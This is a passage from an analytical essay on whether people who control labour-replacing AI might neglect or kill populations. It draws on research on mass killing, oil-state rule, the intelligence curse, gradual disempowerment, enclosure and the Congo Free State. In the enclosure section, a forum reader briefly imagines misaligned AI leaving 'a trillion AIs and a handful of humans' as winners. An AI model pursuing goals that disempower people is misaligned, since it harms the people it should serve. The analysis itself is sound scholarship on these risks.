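The model also treats every dollar as equally valuable, so a ruler with $5 trillion gains as much from the next billion as a ruler with nothing. This may be roughly right for a government that competes with others and can always spend more on its army, but it is probably wrong for a controller who mainly wants to live well.

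The fall of *t* to zero is a further inference, but it follows closely from the assumption that AI replaces most labour, since people who live entirely on transfers return at most part of what they receive. The cost of killing, *c*, is more uncertain. Autonomous weapons might reduce the money and soldiers needed, but *c* should also include the risk that a rival controller intervenes or retaliates, which could be far larger than the cost of the weapons.

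The inference about the sharing constraint is the least certain. A controller with an obedient army would have little reason to fear a revolt, and that fear is one of the main things that force rulers to share. In the model, being less constrained to share makes killing less attractive, because a controller who can refuse to pay doesn't need to kill anyone to save the money. Courts or voters could still impose sharing, but if they were strong enough to take half of a controller's profits, they would normally be strong enough to prevent mass murder too. The motive to kill becomes dangerous only when people can enforce payment but can't protect lives. That could happen if foreign governments were willing to impose sanctions over unpaid shares but not to go to war over a massacre. It could also happen during a transition, when controllers expect a sharing rule to take effect soon and nobody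 can yet restrain them.

Even then, a controller could reduce the number of claimants without mass killing. The model treats expulsion as equivalent, and a controller could also withdraw people's citizenship, exclude the residents of a province from payment or refuse to register births. These measures save the same money and are much less likely to provoke a war, so a purely greedy controller would presumably try them first. People with no other income could still die from neglect.

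The model's predictions about controllers are especially uncertain for two reasons. Its ruling group includes a large part of the population, whereas a controller's circle might number a few hundred. The model also assumes that the group acts as a single decision-maker, which is unrealistic for millions of people but would be closer to the truth for one person commanding machines.

### Ideology, war and threatened rule

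Many researchers look for other causes of mass killing. According to Esteban and colleagues' summary, a 2004 study by Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that mass killing in civil wars is especially likely when guerrillas are strong and have popular support. In such a war, a government may attack civilians to avoid defeat, because they feed, hide and join the guerrillas. It would have this motive even in a country without oil. Esteban and colleagues' model leaves out this motive because the winner starts killing only after the fighting is over, though they concede that armed groups sometimes carry out mass killings while still fighting.

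Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, looking for what distinguished the 35 that led to genocide or to politicide, the mass murder of political opponents. A reader's summary, *journal report* (2006), lists her six risk factors: political upheaval, an earlier genocide, an elite with an exclusionary ideology (one that denies some category of people a place in the country), autocratic rule, an elite drawn from an ethnic minority, and little foreign trade. According to the same summary, Harff did not find that poverty predicted genocide.

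Her sample contains only states already in crisis, and 91 of the 126 crises (72%) did not lead to genocide or politicide, so upheaval is not enough on its own. *Why Genocide Occurs* (2016) looks for combinations of conditions instead of separate risk factors. It applies qualitative comparative analysis, which sorts cases by the conditions present in each, to 139 cases with and without genocide. It finds that genocide occurs when a state has an autocratic regime, an elite whose ethnicity is politically salient, and either an exclusionary ideology or political upheaval. Natural resources are not part of this combination.

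Neither approach allows confident prediction. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, tested Harff's model on more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. The role of autocracy is also disputed. Most of the studies that Esteban and colleagues review found autocracies more likely to commit mass killings, but in their own tests this effect was no longer significant once they allowed for the persistence of killing from year to year and for some of the unmeasured differences between countries. Autocracy may still raise the risk, because statistical methods that remove lasting differences between countries may also remove the effect of a regime that was autocratic throughout the period studied.

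Ideology explains cases in which killing made no financial sense, such as Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. The regime had few rents and needed people's labour, so under the economists' condition we would expect no mass killing there. Esteban and colleagues mention Cambodia, Stalin's Soviet Union and China during the Cultural Revolution as examples of governments that killed without facing an armed rebellion. They point out that the state controlled most of the economy in these countries. But a state that controls what workers produce still needs the workers, unlike one with an income that requires no labour, and in their model the loss of workers is the main reason not to kill.

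Ideology also helps to explain the choice of victims. In the model, every member of the other group is an equally good target, because each has the same claim on the revenue. Real perpetrators select people by religion, descent, education or supposed loyalty, and often kill members of their own ethnic group. Someone motivated only by income would care about these traits only as a convenient way of deciding who gets paid. Political conditions may also explain why rulers with large rents and poor populations so often refrain from killing, as the rulers of most oil states have.

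The two kinds of explanation can both be true of the same massacre. The economists draw on the political scientist Scott Straus's account of Darfur, which describes a state that directed violence against a particular ethnic population and intended to destroy a substantial part of it. Sudan's oil may have made this population more expensive to include in a political settlement, while the conflict and the government's view of its opponents determined whom it attacked. Mann also holds that every case of ethnic cleansing involves material interests, usually because members of one group come to believe that they have a collective economic interest against another. On his account the belief matters, and it could be false. A ruling group might kill people who cost it nothing because its members had adopted an ideology in which those people were a burden, the word Kaczynski used for workers replaced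 by machines. Where settlers wanted land that other people lived on, as in gold-rush California, the economic interest was real and didn't depend on any duty to share.

Applying this research to AI again requires inference. A controller who took power in a coup would probably meet two of Harff's conditions, autocracy and upheaval. An elite of company heads or officials might have neither a salient ethnicity nor an exclusionary ideology, although a belief that people without useful work have no claim on society would be close to an exclusionary ideology. That belief could outlast the takeover, but the fear of losing power would fade once the controller was secure.

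## Oil states: rulers who live on rents instead of labour

Some governments already manage without most of their people's work. An oilfield brings in a lot of money and employs few people, and the government collects the rents. Political scientists call such a country a *rentier state*. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) gives a widely used definition: foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly, and only a few people help to produce them. Esteban and colleagues linked large rents to mass killing, but most oil states have never had a massacre on that scale, so this section looks at how their rulers treat people in ordinary years.

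### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil brought all three countries a great deal of money within a generation, but their people fared very differently. The figures below on rents and child deaths in Oman and Equatorial Guinea come from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, as quoted in *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI. The incomes are rounded World Bank estimates, and the last row gives approximate Freedom House scores for political rights and civil liberties.

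| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from oil and gas | About 30% of state revenue | Over $8,000 per person a year (1995–2014) | Over $8,000 per person a year (1995–2014) |
| National income per person, early 2020s | About $90,000 | About $20,000 | About $7,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births | 3 (2010) | 159 (1971), 9 (2010) | 263 (1971), 109 (2010) |
| Freedom score out of 100 | Nearly 100 | About 25 | About 5 |

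Norway found its oil in 1969, when it already had a stable democracy, a competent civil service and little corruption. The state saves its oil income in a fund that, according to *The Intelligence Curse*, is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Norway shares its rents well, but its government has always depended on its people. Most adults have jobs and pay tax, and about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil.

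Oman comes closer to the situation that AI might create. Sultan Qaboos, who took the throne in 1970, built up public services so quickly that child mortality fell far below the Middle Eastern average of 32 per 1,000. But Omanis did not gain political power. The sultan ruled by decree, and Oman still bans political parties. Migrant workers, mostly from South Asia, make up around two-fifths of the population and do most of the work in private firms. Their right to stay depends on an employer, and until 2021 they generally needed that employer's consent to change jobs. They cannot vote and rarely become citizens.

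Oman treats its citizens better than its migrant workers, although it depends more on the migrants' work, so people's safety and comfort do not always depend on how much others need their work. The state could collect its oil money without most citizens' work, yet it gives them public jobs and subsidies because they have a political claim on the ruler. The economy would stop without the migrants, but they receive wages and little else. Employers can easily replace any one migrant and the state can deport him, so individual migrants have almost no bargaining power. With transformative AI, the people of the controller's own country might be in the position of Omani citizens, while most of the world would have even less than the migrants, since nobody would need its work either.

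The mass killings in Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, happened before it had oil. Francisco Macías Nguema became president at independence in 1968 and killed politicians, officials, teachers and anyone else he suspected of opposing him. Most estimates put the dead in the tens of thousands, in a country of around 300,000 people, and much of the population fled abroad. Macías depended on labour, because the country lived largely on cocoa. When the Nigerian workers on the plantations left in the mid-1970s, he forced his own citizens to replace them. His nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979, had him shot and took over.

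Equatorial Guinea began large-scale oil production only in the mid-1990s. In 2004, US Senate investigators found that a Washington bank had held up to $700 million in accounts for the country's government, its officials and the president's family. A French court later convicted the president's son of embezzlement and confiscated his mansion in Paris. According to Eibl and Hertog, the state barely exists outside its security services, and most of the population lives in abject poverty.

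The change of ruler therefore ended killing on Macías's scale about fifteen years before the oil money arrived. Macías had killed people even though he needed their work, and Obiang did not repeat what his uncle had done when oil made that work unnecessary to him. Obiang's government has jailed and tortured opponents, but for most people the main danger has been neglect. If the country had about 30,000 births in 2010, its child mortality rate meant some 3,000 more deaths that year than Oman's rate would have. Oman is an unusually demanding comparison, and against the sub-Saharan average of 89 per 1,000 the figure is about 600. Even so, neglect that continues for decades can kill as many people as a massacre.

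### How oil money is supposed to make government worse

Ross groups the proposed causes of the resource curse under three headings. Under the *rentier effect*, a government with oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may demand less of a say in how the government spends its money. The government can also buy support and crowd out the independent businesses and associations from which an opposition might grow. Under the *repression effect*, the government uses oil money to pay for soldiers and secret police. The *modernisation effect* draws on a theory of democracy. According to this theory, people learn to organise and bargain when they move into schools and skilled occupations, and a country that gets rich from oil can skip this step.

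Ross tested whether oil makes countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, OECD membership and the year. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria scored 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of farm products did not. This is what one would expect if the harm comes from income that requires little labour.

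The damage was also greater in poorer countries. For a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports, Ross's model predicts that a discovery worth $10 billion a year would lower its democracy score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross's evidence on the causes is weaker. If oil harms democracy by making taxes unnecessary, then oil's apparent effect should shrink after accounting for taxes. It shrank by 17%, compared with 7% after accounting for government consumption and 6% for military spending. Ross himself calls these tests crude, and they leave most of the correlation unexplained. When he added a separate term for the Arabian Peninsula, the effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect the history of one region.

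### The challenge and the reply

A country such as Saudi Arabia might have become an autocracy without any oil. To account for this, researchers can compare each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything about it that never changes. Ross reports in a footnote that oil's effect is no longer statistically significant when he does this. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, a 2011 article by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, used such comparisons with data going back to 1800 and found no evidence of a resource curse. Haber and Menaldo also followed 53 resource-reliant countries over time and judged that resources had helped or made no difference to 45 of them, leaving at most eight that might have suffered.

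Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis with the same data and agreed with them about most of the period. But they object that the early data could hardly reveal a curse, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per inhabitant before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the rents from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and the money went to the rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross also point out that following 53 resource-rich countries cannot settle the matter without a comparison group. Most of the 53 became a little more democratic, but countries without oil moved much further towards democracy.

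Other research mostly supports this reply. Lall reanalysed the data after estimating missing values and found the same break in the 1970s. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) found that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Many countries were democratising anyway, so the better figure is the change relative to the general trend among these oil producers. That change was about 9 percentage points after fifteen years. After the peak, government revenue fell, protests grew and elections became more competitive.

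Ross (2015) reviewed the research and concluded that there is robust evidence that petroleum helps authoritarian regimes survive. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, accept that substantial evidence supports this narrower claim but see no consensus on whether a political resource curse exists in general. The claim that oil destroys democracies has much less support. The distinction matters for AI because the best evidence concerns rulers who were already unaccountable when the money arrived.

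Oil did little harm to democracy while private firms kept the rents, and AI companies currently keep theirs. If AI follows the same pattern, its political effects would be small until governments taxed or took over the companies on a large scale. But the pattern may well not hold, because the oil companies mostly sent their money abroad, while an AI company might use its money to gain influence at home.

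### Why elites shared power, and what happens if they no longer have to

Eibl and Hertog try to explain why Oman's ruler was generous and Equatorial Guinea's was not. They assume that rulers want above all to stay in power and, after that, to enrich themselves. They argue that such rulers share the rents with a small circle unless a credible threat of revolt leads them to build a welfare state. Qaboos of Oman came to the throne during a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Obiang of Equatorial Guinea inherited a country whose political class his uncle had killed or driven out.

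The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson had earlier used a similar threat to explain democracy, in the paper *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) and the book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their account, a rich elite rules a poor majority that can sometimes organise a revolution, for example during a depression or after a lost war. The elite can use force, but that is costly and may fail. It can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know it will break the promise once the threat of revolution has passed. Giving them the vote is more convincing because it lets them decide how wealth is shared in future.

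Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poor would settle for $20 billion a year and can threaten a revolution in one year out of ten. The elite will pay only in the years when it is afraid, so its promise of $20 billion a year is worth an average of $2 billion, and the poor will prefer to revolt. The vote gets them the full sum every year. In this account, democracy comes from a threat that is serious but temporary. If the poor could threaten a revolution every year, the elite would have to keep its promise and could hold on to power. The result could be welfare without democracy, which is roughly what Omanis have. When protests broke out in Oman in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 new jobs.

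Surveillance and an army of obedient machines could make it impossible for the poor to revolt, and the elite would then have no reason to offer them money or votes. In countries that are already democratic, Acemoglu and Robinson expect the elite to accept taxation as long as it would lose more from a coup. Factory owners have usually had more to lose from a coup than landowners, because unrest disrupts factories sooner than farms. Automation would weaken this restraint, since owners who employ no workers don't have to fear strikes.

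Scholars dispute whether their theory fits the historical record. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico, for instance, argue that part of Britain's elite extended the vote because it wanted politicians to provide clean water and other public services instead of competing through patronage. If elites sometimes share power for reasons of their own, democracy might survive even if revolution became impossible. The theory also gives no reason for mass killing once revolt is impossible. As in Esteban and colleagues' model, an elite that nobody can force to share would be more likely to neglect people than to kill them.

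### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply the logic of the oil state to AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. States and companies look after people for two reasons. People earn them money, through taxes or profits, and people can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolts.
2. AI that replaces labour brings in the money without the people. States live on taxes from AI companies and their customers, and those companies pay for machines instead of staff.
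3. Schools, salaries and support for the unemployed then bring no financial return, so states and companies stop paying for them.
4. People without wages also stop mattering as customers. Companies sell land, energy, chips and robots to one another and to governments, for whatever ends their owners have.
5. A state that taxed its AI companies to give everyone an income might fall behind states that didn't.
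6. Most people therefore depend on charity at best. At worst they cannot earn enough to live on, and nobody steps in.

Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and its army, and AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to prepare their people for other work, as Saudi Arabia has begun to do. AI gives rulers no such reason. Of 36 oil producers, 33 became more democratic after their production declined, but AI would bring no similar decline. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of it in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 75% in Saudi Arabia.

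A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that wanting a teacher doesn't help if nobody has a reason to pay for the school. This is right about governments that spend only for profit, but Oman also had political motives for spending on health and schools. In the first step of their argument, Drago and Laine themselves give a second reason to look after people, the threat to power. Their argument works only if this reason disappears along with the economic one.

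They reply, in their discussion of Eibl and Hertog, that a frightened autocrat still has an incentive to neglect people and can return to repression once the fright has passed. They add that AI would let the state spot most threats early and defeat an uprising with drones. Oman counts somewhat against the claim that such concessions don't last. Qaboos's troops had defeated the Dhofar rebellion by 1976, but child mortality kept falling for decades afterwards. The point about surveillance and drones is stronger, because no oil state has had such tools. It also makes the intelligence curse depend on automating armies and police at least as much as on automating jobs.

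The step about competition between states depends on what share of output it takes to support people. If a basic income took 30% of output, a state that refused to pay it would gain an advantage over its rivals. In a much richer economy, the same income would take so small a share that a state could pay it and hardly fall behind. The step is most convincing during the transition, when AI has taken the jobs but hasn't yet produced much of the wealth.

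When Drago and Laine announced *The Intelligence Curse* on an internet forum, one reader doubted the standard story of the resource curse and thought that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. The reply cited research on how a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. That research supports the mechanism, but the comparison is still weak. Norway also had a long head start in wealth and education. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, with similar rents and similar poverty in 1970, make a much better pair.

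Another reader thought that the essays put too much weight on slow economic pressures, and that people were more likely to lose control through AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. The reply was that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, and that economic pressures may not take many years if AI speeds everything up. Both could be right, but a slow loss of influence, unlike a coup, leaves voters time to pass laws while they still matter.

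Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a similar outcome, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls it a tail risk, unlikely but very bad, and thinks AI could instead bring great abundance and freedom. Drago and Laine, by contrast, treat the curse as the default outcome.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a parallel argument that doesn't need a greedy ruler. It starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they cannot function without them. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight, which gives it reasons to keep them reasonably content even where elections are weak. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over each of these roles. Governments that automate faster gain an advantage over others, so even leaders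 who dislike the trend have to automate too. Laws and administration may also become too fast and complicated for citizens to follow. Changes in one system also speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their money to lobby for rules that suit them. Eventually, people might keep their formal rights but have no real influence, and might be unable to secure even what they need to live.

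Such a process would amount to neglect by a whole system, without anybody choosing it. Obedient AI could also warn and advise citizens, so that they would notice the drift and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think that noticing may not be enough, because a country that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage. A single controller without serious rivals would not face this pressure and could order the process to stop. The argument therefore applies best to a world of many competing states and companies. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a forum post on how these risks relate, points out that gradual disempowerment might leave power spread among many non-human actors instead of concentrating it in a few hands.

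### Does Norway show that rich democracies stay democratic?

In the comments below that post, two readers disagreed about how far the oil analogy applies. One argued that democracy exists mainly because states need people for skilled work and for war, and that once states no longer need them, nobody will be both able and willing to introduce a basic income. The other answered that this may explain poor countries but not countries that can make everyone fairly rich, because people who already have most of what they want for themselves have less to gain from a coup. Norway didn't become noticeably more authoritarian when it found oil, and this reader thought it would remain a democracy and share the proceeds even if oil rose to 95% of its economy.

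A third participant replied that factions may seize power because they fear for their own survival, a fear that wealth does not remove, and that Congo and Nigeria are more typical than Norway. The defender of the Norwegian example called these cases irrelevant because the claim concerned countries that were already rich and democratic, of which "100% (1/1)" had stayed democratic. The defender also admitted that one case is very little evidence and that Norway's oil income is far below 95% of its economy.

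The evidence goes slightly beyond one case. Ross notes that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Britain or the United States either, although oil was a smaller part of their economies. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, studied 12 countries where oil discoveries had peaked, and compared each with a weighted mixture of similar countries that had not reached such a peak. Democracy ended up 8% lower on average than in the comparison, but India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change. This suggests that a country may not need to be wealthy for its democracy to withstand oil. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, find that Guyana's recent huge oil boom has not changed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts.

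Venezuela complicates the Norwegian example. It had been a democracy for four decades, and one of the richest countries in Latin America for part of that time, before it slid into authoritarian rule after 1999. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to oil. Defenders of the Norwegian example can say that Venezuela was never rich enough to count, but very few countries are rich enough by that standard.

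Fuel exports were about 13% of Norway's economy in 1995, according to Ross, compared with 46% in Kuwait. All of these democracies also kept relying on their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Norway is good evidence that a sudden flow of money doesn't by itself corrupt a sound democracy. But Norway's government has always needed its citizens, so we can't infer from its example whether a democracy would survive if its government could do without them altogether.

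### How oil states have treated people

Subjection has been the most common of the four outcomes, usually in combination with another. Ross lists the 15 countries most reliant on fuel exports, mostly using 1995 figures, and only Venezuela was clearly a democracy at the time. Rulers with a lot of oil money per citizen, as in Kuwait, Qatar or Brunei, combined subjection with generous transfers to citizens. In countries such as Angola, a small circle kept the money and neglected the rest of the population. Transfers without much repression, the outcome that optimists about AI hope for, have been rare outside countries that were democratic before the oil came.

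Mass killing has been less common, but it has happened in several countries on the list. Iraq's government killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988, Syria's government has killed very large numbers of civilians since 2011, and Nigeria's blockade of secessionist Biafra starved hundreds of thousands of people or more during the war of 1967 to 1970. In each case the government was fighting an armed movement for control of the state or part of its territory. The small Gulf monarchies, whose rulers have been richer and more secure, have jailed and exiled opponents but have not massacred their populations. This fits the view that frightened rulers are more dangerous than comfortable ones, although the monarchies also had small populations and foreign protectors.

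Neglect could leave people worse off under AI than in an oil state. Oil wells take up little land, so a government that ignores its people usually leaves them their fields, fishing and small trades. Most poor people in Equatorial Guinea survive this way. If those who controlled AI wanted land for power plants and data centres, and their machines could outcompete every small trader, people might lose these livelihoods.

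## Three historical pursuits of wealth: English enclosure, the Congo Free State and gold-rush California

People have often lost their land to someone richer who could make more money from it. In the three cases below, powerful people took land or labour from weaker people to enrich themselves, but they differed in how much they needed those people's work. English landowners who enclosed the commons still needed farm labourers. King Leopold II of Belgium needed Congolese men to collect the Congo's rubber. Most settlers in gold-rush California wanted the land and had little use for the people who lived on it. Millions of Congolese may have died, far worse than what happened to the English poor, which suggests that being needed for their work is not enough to keep people safe.

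### English enclosure

In 1750, according to the Hoover Institution, the land in over a third of English parishes was not private property in the modern sense. Farmers owned strips scattered across large open fields, and local people had rights over the fields and the common land. They could graze animals on the stubble after the harvest, cut turf and gorse for fuel, and dig stone and clay for building. The University of Oxford's *Enclosing the English Commons* explains that tenants without a strip also had some of these rights by custom, provided they could afford to raise a calf.

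Enclosure abolished these rights and divided the land into compact private farms. At first, enclosing a whole parish required every landowner's agreement. Parliament then let the owners of about three-quarters of the land, measured by value, overrule the rest. A few large owners could therefore outvote many small ones, and people who used the commons but owned no land had no vote.

Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe how commissioners, usually three, then heard everyone's claims and drew up a new map. Many rights to the commons were informal and hard to prove, and some brought no compensation. The owners also had to pay for lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences, at an average of at least £12 an acre. A farmer with 20 acres might owe £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and those who couldn't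 borrow the money may have had to sell. After the enclosure of Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families owned 63% of the parish.

The effect of enclosure on harvests is hard to measure because parishes chose whether to apply. Those that had already enclosed much of their land had less to gain and were less likely to apply. Heldring and colleagues address this by using differences between the parliamentary committees that checked the petitions. A parish had a better chance of success if similar petitions from nearby parishes usually passed, and this had little to do with its own soil or farmers. They estimate that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% and inequality in landholding by 0.22 on a scale from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). The average parish scored 0.74.

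The 45% applies only to parishes where the committee's decision determined whether enclosure went ahead. For parishes in general, the estimated effect is 75 to 78% smaller, or roughly 10%. The economic historian Robert Allen first found no significant difference in productivity between open and enclosed farms, and in a later study found wheat yields only 1.9% higher on enclosed land. Rents did rise, which Allen took as a sign that inequality had grown a great deal. Researchers disagree about how much extra food enclosure produced, but both sides think it made the countryside more unequal.

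Enclosure mainly benefited large landowners and the owners of tithes (the right to a tenth of the harvest), who received land in exchange for that right. Rosenman, in *On Enclosure Acts and the Commons*, notes that landowners added some former commons to their estates for show, as broad vistas and carefully designed wild areas. Small farmers and people who had lived partly off the commons lost out. In Northamptonshire, according to the Cato Institute, the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes that enclosed and did not change in the others. More people also left the enclosed parishes. Karl Marx thought that enclosure had driven them into the factories, and Heldring and colleagues partly confirm this. Migrants from enclosed parishes were more likely to move to industrial areas, mostly because they lived closer to them, but were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing.

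The historian E. P. Thompson, from whom Frase took the word "exterminism", called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery". Most scholars now find little corruption in the process, but a legal procedure can still be unfair if the people who gain from it write the rules.

Nobody organised the killing of the people dispossessed by enclosure, and there was no mass death. England's population more than doubled between 1760 and 1830. Landowners still had to hire people to plough and harvest, and growing industries employed others. The Poor Law acted as a sharing constraint by obliging each parish to support its destitute, and landowners paid much of the cost. Enclosure ended mainly because it was complete. By about 1900, virtually all of England was in private, consolidated ownership, according to NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*.

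### Enclosure as a warning about AI and as a success story

Two readers argued about enclosure in the comments on *The Problem*, an essay by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) on the danger of AI that pursues the wrong goals. The first reader thought that economic agents much smarter than today's firms could dispossess most people without breaking any rules, using only advertising, small print, lobbying and new laws. This reader cited enclosure as a precedent, saying that an elite "deliberately impoverished most of the country to enrich themselves" while the economy as a whole did well.

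The second reader replied that the example proves the opposite. In the century after the main wave of enclosure, England led the industrial revolution, and living standards rose for every class. Enclosure probably helped by making food more plentiful. This reader conceded that some people lost, but said reforms of this kind usually create far more winners than losers. The first reader answered that the peasants' way of life had disappeared, that the government had killed those who resisted, and that most of the new landless workers stayed poor for the rest of their lives. This reader added that AI might also create more winners than losers, but the winners could be "a trillion AIs and a handful of humans".

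The first reader overstates the scale and the violence. By 1750 most parishes had little open land left to enclose, so the parliamentary acts can't have impoverished most of the country. Governments did kill people who resisted enclosure, but the worst bloodshed came long before those acts, in 1549, when a royal army killed perhaps 3,000 rebels in Norfolk who had torn down fences. Protests against the parliamentary enclosures mostly ended in arrests. But the point about legality holds, because landowners took away part of many people's living by a public procedure, with notices on the church door, and the losers could do little about it.

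English people eventually became much richer, but enclosure can explain only a limited part of this if it raised yields by 10% or less in most places. For several decades after about 1790, a period economists call Engels' pause, output per worker grew but wages hardly did. A labourer who lost his grazing rights in 1790 at age 30 would probably have died before wages rose much. His grandchildren gained because employers competed for workers, and workers could strike and eventually vote.

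Transformative AI would remove the first of these causes and weaken the others, so England's later prosperity is weak evidence of how people would fare after losing their livelihoods to AI. Enclosure is better evidence for the narrower claim that people who get rich by taking over other people's resources may feel no need to kill them. Even that evidence comes from a country where the rich needed labourers and had to pay for poor relief.

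By contrast, Vipra argues in *AI automation is enclosure* that gaps in the law let AI companies enclose people's intellectual capacity without asking or paying them, and that this would probably impoverish a significant share of the world's population. She proposes a tax on data to fund a universal basic income, following Thomas Paine, who argued in 1797 that landowners owed everyone compensation for the loss of a common inheritance. Such a payment would have been affordable in Paine's time too if enclosure was as productive as its supporters said, but Parliament, where the landowners sat, never adopted his plan.

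### The Congo Free State

Leopold II acquired the Congo in 1885 as his personal colony, after convincing the other European powers that he wanted to end the slave trade there. The territory was supposed to stay open to traders of all nations, but it cost him a great deal to run, and in 1891 and 1892 he declared all land and raw materials to be the property of his state. The pneumatic tyre had just created a huge demand for rubber, which grew wild in the northern forests. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how Leopold then granted two companies, Abir and Anversoise, the sole right to collect it in two river basins. The state took 2% of the profits, and Leopold held a majority stake in both.

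Collecting the rubber took a lot of labour but hardly any equipment or training. One or two European agents at each trading post counted the men in the surrounding villages and demanded about 4 kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. As the nearby vines ran out, the men had to go further. Around the town of Baringa, they spent about 10 of every 14 days in the forest.

The agents earned more when they delivered more rubber. Armed guards called sentries enforced the quotas. Each post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles and another 65 to 100 with simpler guns in the villages. The companies recruited most sentries from other parts of the Congo so that they would be willing to attack the villagers. The sentries whipped or killed men who missed their quotas, and held their families hostage. To show that they had not wasted ammunition, the sentries had to bring back a human hand for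 every bullet. In 1903 one post received 17,600 cartridges.

The companies killed mainly to frighten the survivors into working, and many more people died indirectly. Men who spent most of their time in the forest couldn't tend their fields, and the sentries raided the livestock. Hungry people died more easily of disease, especially sleeping sickness, which was spreading at the time. Nobody set out to depopulate the Congo, and the deaths deprived the companies of workers.

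Lowes and Montero give an estimate of 10 million deaths, about half the population. Other published estimates run from little more than a million to about 13 million. They vary so much mainly because nobody knows how many people lived in the Congo in 1885. Officials first attempted a general count in the 1920s and arrived at roughly 10 million. The population would therefore have fallen by 10 million if it started at 20 million, but by only 2 million if it started at 12 million. That loss includes not only deaths but also people who fled across the border and children who were never born because couples were separated or starving.

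The estimates also differ in scope. Lowes and Montero apply the 10 million figure to the whole Congo between 1880 and 1920 in one place, and attribute these deaths to the brutality of rubber collection in another. But the two concessions covered only part of the country and lasted 14 years, and some of the disease would have spread without them. The rubber regime probably caused well under 10 million deaths, though even 1 million would make it one of the worst crimes of its time.

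In Esteban and colleagues' model, rulers spare people whose work brings in money. That gives workers little protection when rulers want quick returns, as in the Congo. Agents there were paid for each month's rubber and lost nothing if a village was empty five years later. The vines were running out, and plantations in Asia would soon produce rubber more cheaply, so even a company that planned ahead had little reason to keep its workers alive for the long term.

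By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the rubber vines. Reports of atrocities, including one by the British consul Roger Casement, had caused an outcry in Europe. Abir and Anversoise withdrew in 1906, and Belgium took the colony away from Leopold in 1908. We can't tell how much the outcry would have achieved by itself, because the business was failing anyway. Forced labour continued under Belgian rule, though with far less killing.

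Leopold's conduct at home suggests that his character alone does not explain the mass death he presided over in the Congo. In Belgium he was a fairly ordinary constitutional monarch who had to work with a parliament, and most Belgian men got the vote during his reign. He never visited the Congo, where he had no parliament or voters to deal with.

The damage has lasted for more than a century. Lowes and Montero compare people who now live just inside the old concession boundaries with people just outside them. The companies' borders followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those inside have about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, are about 26% less wealthy, and are shorter for their age. In a survey of 520 people in the town of Gemena, village chiefs inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been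 elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. The companies had replaced or killed chiefs who would not enforce the quotas, and the families of some replacements may have kept the chieftaincy. People with roots in the concessions were also more trusting and more willing to share, perhaps because they could not rely on their chiefs. The comparison probably understates the total harm, because the areas just outside the concessions were also under Leopold's rule.

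### Gold-rush California

The demographer Sherburne Cook estimated that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1845 to 100,000 in 1850, 35,000 in 1860 and 20,000 in 1880. Over the same period, gold and farmland drew settlers from all over the world. *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era* (Ostler 2021) gives the non-Native population as 7,300 in 1845, 93,000 in 1850 and 362,000 in 1860.

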